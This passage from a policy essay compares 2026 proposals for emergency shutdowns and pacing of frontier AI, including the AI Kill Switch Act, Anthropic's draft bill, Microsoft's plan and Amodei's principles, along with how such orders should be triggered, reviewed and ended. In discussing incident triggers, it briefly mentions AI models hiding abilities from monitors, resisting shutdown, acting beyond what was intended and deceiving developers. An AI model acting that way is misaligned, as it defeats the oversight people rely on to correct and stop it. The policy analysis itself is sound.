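None of the proposals in this part is law. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations for emergency shutdowns and state safety standards that California published on 18 November. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would create a separate emergency authority.

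Companies have also made proposals. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, reports that Anthropic confirmed in October that it had drafted a bill that would let a judge block a release. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Microsoft published *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) in December.

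| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | An emergency in which a company will not contain its system | No fixed standard yet | State officials | Left to legislation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident", such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | A finding that the incident has happened, outside testing | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence director | The Secretary reconsiders on request; then a federal appeals court |
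| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | No fixed standard in the announcement | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | "Due process", without details in the announcement |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion of damage | Enough to persuade a judge | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | A judge considers the case before any block |
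| Microsoft | A capability too consequential to leave to private decisions | Mandatory government tests of the most advanced models, among other things | Governments, under powers set out in advance | No appeal process in the executive summary |
| Amodei's principles | A model passes a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Tests by the government or licensed third parties | A qualified government agency | A defined administrative process |

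The entries for Amodei's thresholds and process come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors.

California's and the SAFE AI Act's triggers are the vaguest. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" call for judgement rather than measurement. Vague wording lets officials respond to unforeseen dangers, but it also lets them act on very little evidence, or do nothing and say the standard was not met. Listing examples in the law, with an open category for other dangers, would reduce both problems.

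The AI Kill Switch Act has a much more detailed trigger, which is both too wide and too narrow. It defines a loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and it sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, that could include an agent that tidies up files nobody asked it to touch, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Either limit would probably exclude the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced.

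The bill's emergency power can also be used only after a covered incident. An incident can be covered even if nobody is hurt, such as when a model hides its abilities from a monitor or resists a shutdown. But a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon would not be enough.

Anthropic's draft would allow action before any harm occurs, but only if the danger is imminent. Critics said the draft let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Neely replies that a threshold for blocking a release does not declare smaller harms acceptable. That is right, because fines and lawsuits can deal with smaller harms. Neely's own worry seems more serious. A company that writes its own rule tends to set a standard it can meet, and much depends on how the bill defines "imminent" and who has to prove it.

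Two proposals drop the requirement for an emergency. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before the release of any advanced model it covers (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Amodei's principles would let an agency stop a training run as well as a release, which Parekh calls close to a "license to train". Both proposals avoid arguments about whether a danger is imminent, but they make the quality of the tests much more important, and tests are bad at showing that a danger is absent.

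Amodei's speed limit needs the least evidence. It would make a developer wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has begun with 14. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, the legal wait would let it use its newest model for this research only 25% to 50% of the time, compared with about 88% under a 14-day wait. Compliance with the wait is easy to check, though someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. The limit also applies whether or not a particular model is dangerous, so some of the delay will always be unnecessary.

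Microsoft's plan comes closest to matching the response to the evidence. Governments would start by demanding more information, testing and safeguards, and could then restrict access to computing power or impose "stronger public control". Legislators would set out these powers before a crisis. The hardest part is deciding what evidence would justify moving from one step to the next, and the plan leaves this open.

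Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it. This criticism is fair for most proposals, but some do cover the ability to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the means to shut down their systems, California would make them demonstrate that they can do so, and Microsoft wants the most consequential systems to have a tested external "safety brake".

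The proposals also have to settle whether states can go further than Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills before Congress would have overridden stronger state laws. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should take the lead because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. This argument has merit for shutdown orders, since one state's order could cut off users in every other state, but it is a weaker reason to stop states from requiring tests or reports.

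### Companies that pace themselves

Anthropic has acted without waiting for a law. Besides its 14-day rule, it has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to relying on such restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Bank supervisors work similarly, but with government backing. Evaluators who lack that backing and earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn will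 eventually want jobs at the company.

Karpf was writing in September about Amodei's first essay. The November principles partly answer his objection by proposing an agency that could block Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's essay from the same day does not answer it, because it specifies no role for government or means of enforcement. The objection still applies to Anthropic's current actions, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

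The remedy is to ensure that evaluators don't depend on the company for money or goodwill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that the government, not AI companies, must set binding standards, and that audits must be mandatory and independent. California's advisers suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies. At a state hearing in October, a METR staff member said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that the work would continue. Voluntary steps are still useful in the meantime because companies can take them immediately.

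### Emergency powers that stay

A government that gains the power to switch off AI systems may keep using it after the danger has passed, or use it against companies it dislikes. Emergency powers can last for decades. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it annually for more than 45 years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but it usually has to override a presidential veto.

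Orders restricting AI could be especially hard to end. An official who lifts one too early may get the blame for a disaster, while few people will notice the benefits lost if it continues. Nobody can prove that a model is safe, so officials will always have a reason to keep the order in place.

Governments will improvise if they lack the power to intervene, as the United States did in June, so refusing to create that power would not remove the problem. A law that names the trigger, the decision-maker and the route of appeal would probably restrain officials more than the current lack of one.

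### The lead over China

Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If Chinese developers continued, a long American pause could leave the most capable models with companies that face fewer restrictions. The action threshold formula includes this risk as d, the chance that acting causes a loss as large as the one it prevents.

The size of that chance depends on how long the halt lasts. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of a lead that size if rivals kept going at full speed, and a year's halt could use up all of it. The argument is therefore strong against a long halt in one country, but weak against a short halt or the withdrawal of a single product while research continues. Developers can also lose a lead through theft, and Anthropic is using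 part of its delay to secure its models' weights.

But four separate six-week delays would add up to nearly six months. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing limits with China. Amodei's essay welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, though the hotline doesn't commit either of them to stop.

### When the cure does more harm

A broad intervention can also kill people. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimate that people used less heating as a result, and that the additional deaths in cold weather outnumbered deaths from the accident itself. These deaths were easy to overlook. The comparison cannot show whether the shutdown prevented another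 accident.

Withdrawing a widely used AI model could do similar damage if hospitals or power companies had come to depend on it. The direct cost of most of the proposals would fall on a few large companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Users would lose more than these companies. The bill directs officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write its rules, and suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. That seems a sensible minimum for any shutdown power, because it lowers C without reducing how much harm the shutdown prevents.

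### Stopping the intervention

An intervention can end on a date, when someone meets a condition, or when an authority changes its mind. Anthropic's current measures include the first two. The 14-day wait is predictable, but it ends regardless of what the company has learned. The pause on releases ends when the filters improve. That is the right kind of condition, but without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether the company has met it.

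The FAA set better conditions for ending its grounding of the 737 MAX. The order had no expiry date and lasted 20 months, much longer than Boeing had hoped. In August 2020 the FAA published the changes it planned to require and invited comments. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020, but before returning to service each plane needed new software that compared readings from two sensors, wiring changes, a sensor test and a flight without passengers, and pilots needed new training. These conditions dealt with the causes of the crashes, and inspectors could check them one plane at a time.

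Nobody can yet write such a complete list for a model that deceives its developer, because nobody knows which repair would be enough. An expiry date is more important for these dangers, but if an order lapses automatically, a missed deadline could release a dangerous model. The best arrangement is probably to let an official alone issue an order for perhaps two weeks, and to allow a longer one only if a court or another independent body agrees. If that body has not ruled when the first order expires, the restriction should stay in place if the feared harm is catastrophic and irreversible, and lapse otherwise. Each renewal should require new evidence, or at least an account of what the authority did to look for it.

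Expiry dates are not a complete protection. Congress gave some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an end date of 2005, then extended them repeatedly, and the last of them lapsed only in 2020. But each extension forced a debate, and the powers ended without Congress having to repeal them. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such date. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. The request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company has 60 days from the original order to go to court. If it does not, the order could continue indefinitely.

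An intervention can also end in stages. In the example with three responses, suppose the developer of a withdrawn model repairs it and the probability of harm falls from 12% to 4%. The best response is then to restore access for vetted customers only, and the authority should widen access when the probability falls below 2.25%. Each stage also produces new evidence, as long as a failure among the first customers could be contained.

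After an intervention, someone other than the people who ordered it should investigate whether it was right, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would help by requiring companies to preserve the weights and records of any system they shut down, and requiring the Secretary to report to Congress on the reasons for the order. Investigators could then test the stopped model in isolation, using better methods than officials had at the time, and publish how likely the danger now seems. Finding the model harmless would not prove the order wrong, since officials could only use the evidence they had. But after a dozen such reviews, a government would have some idea how often its alarms were false.
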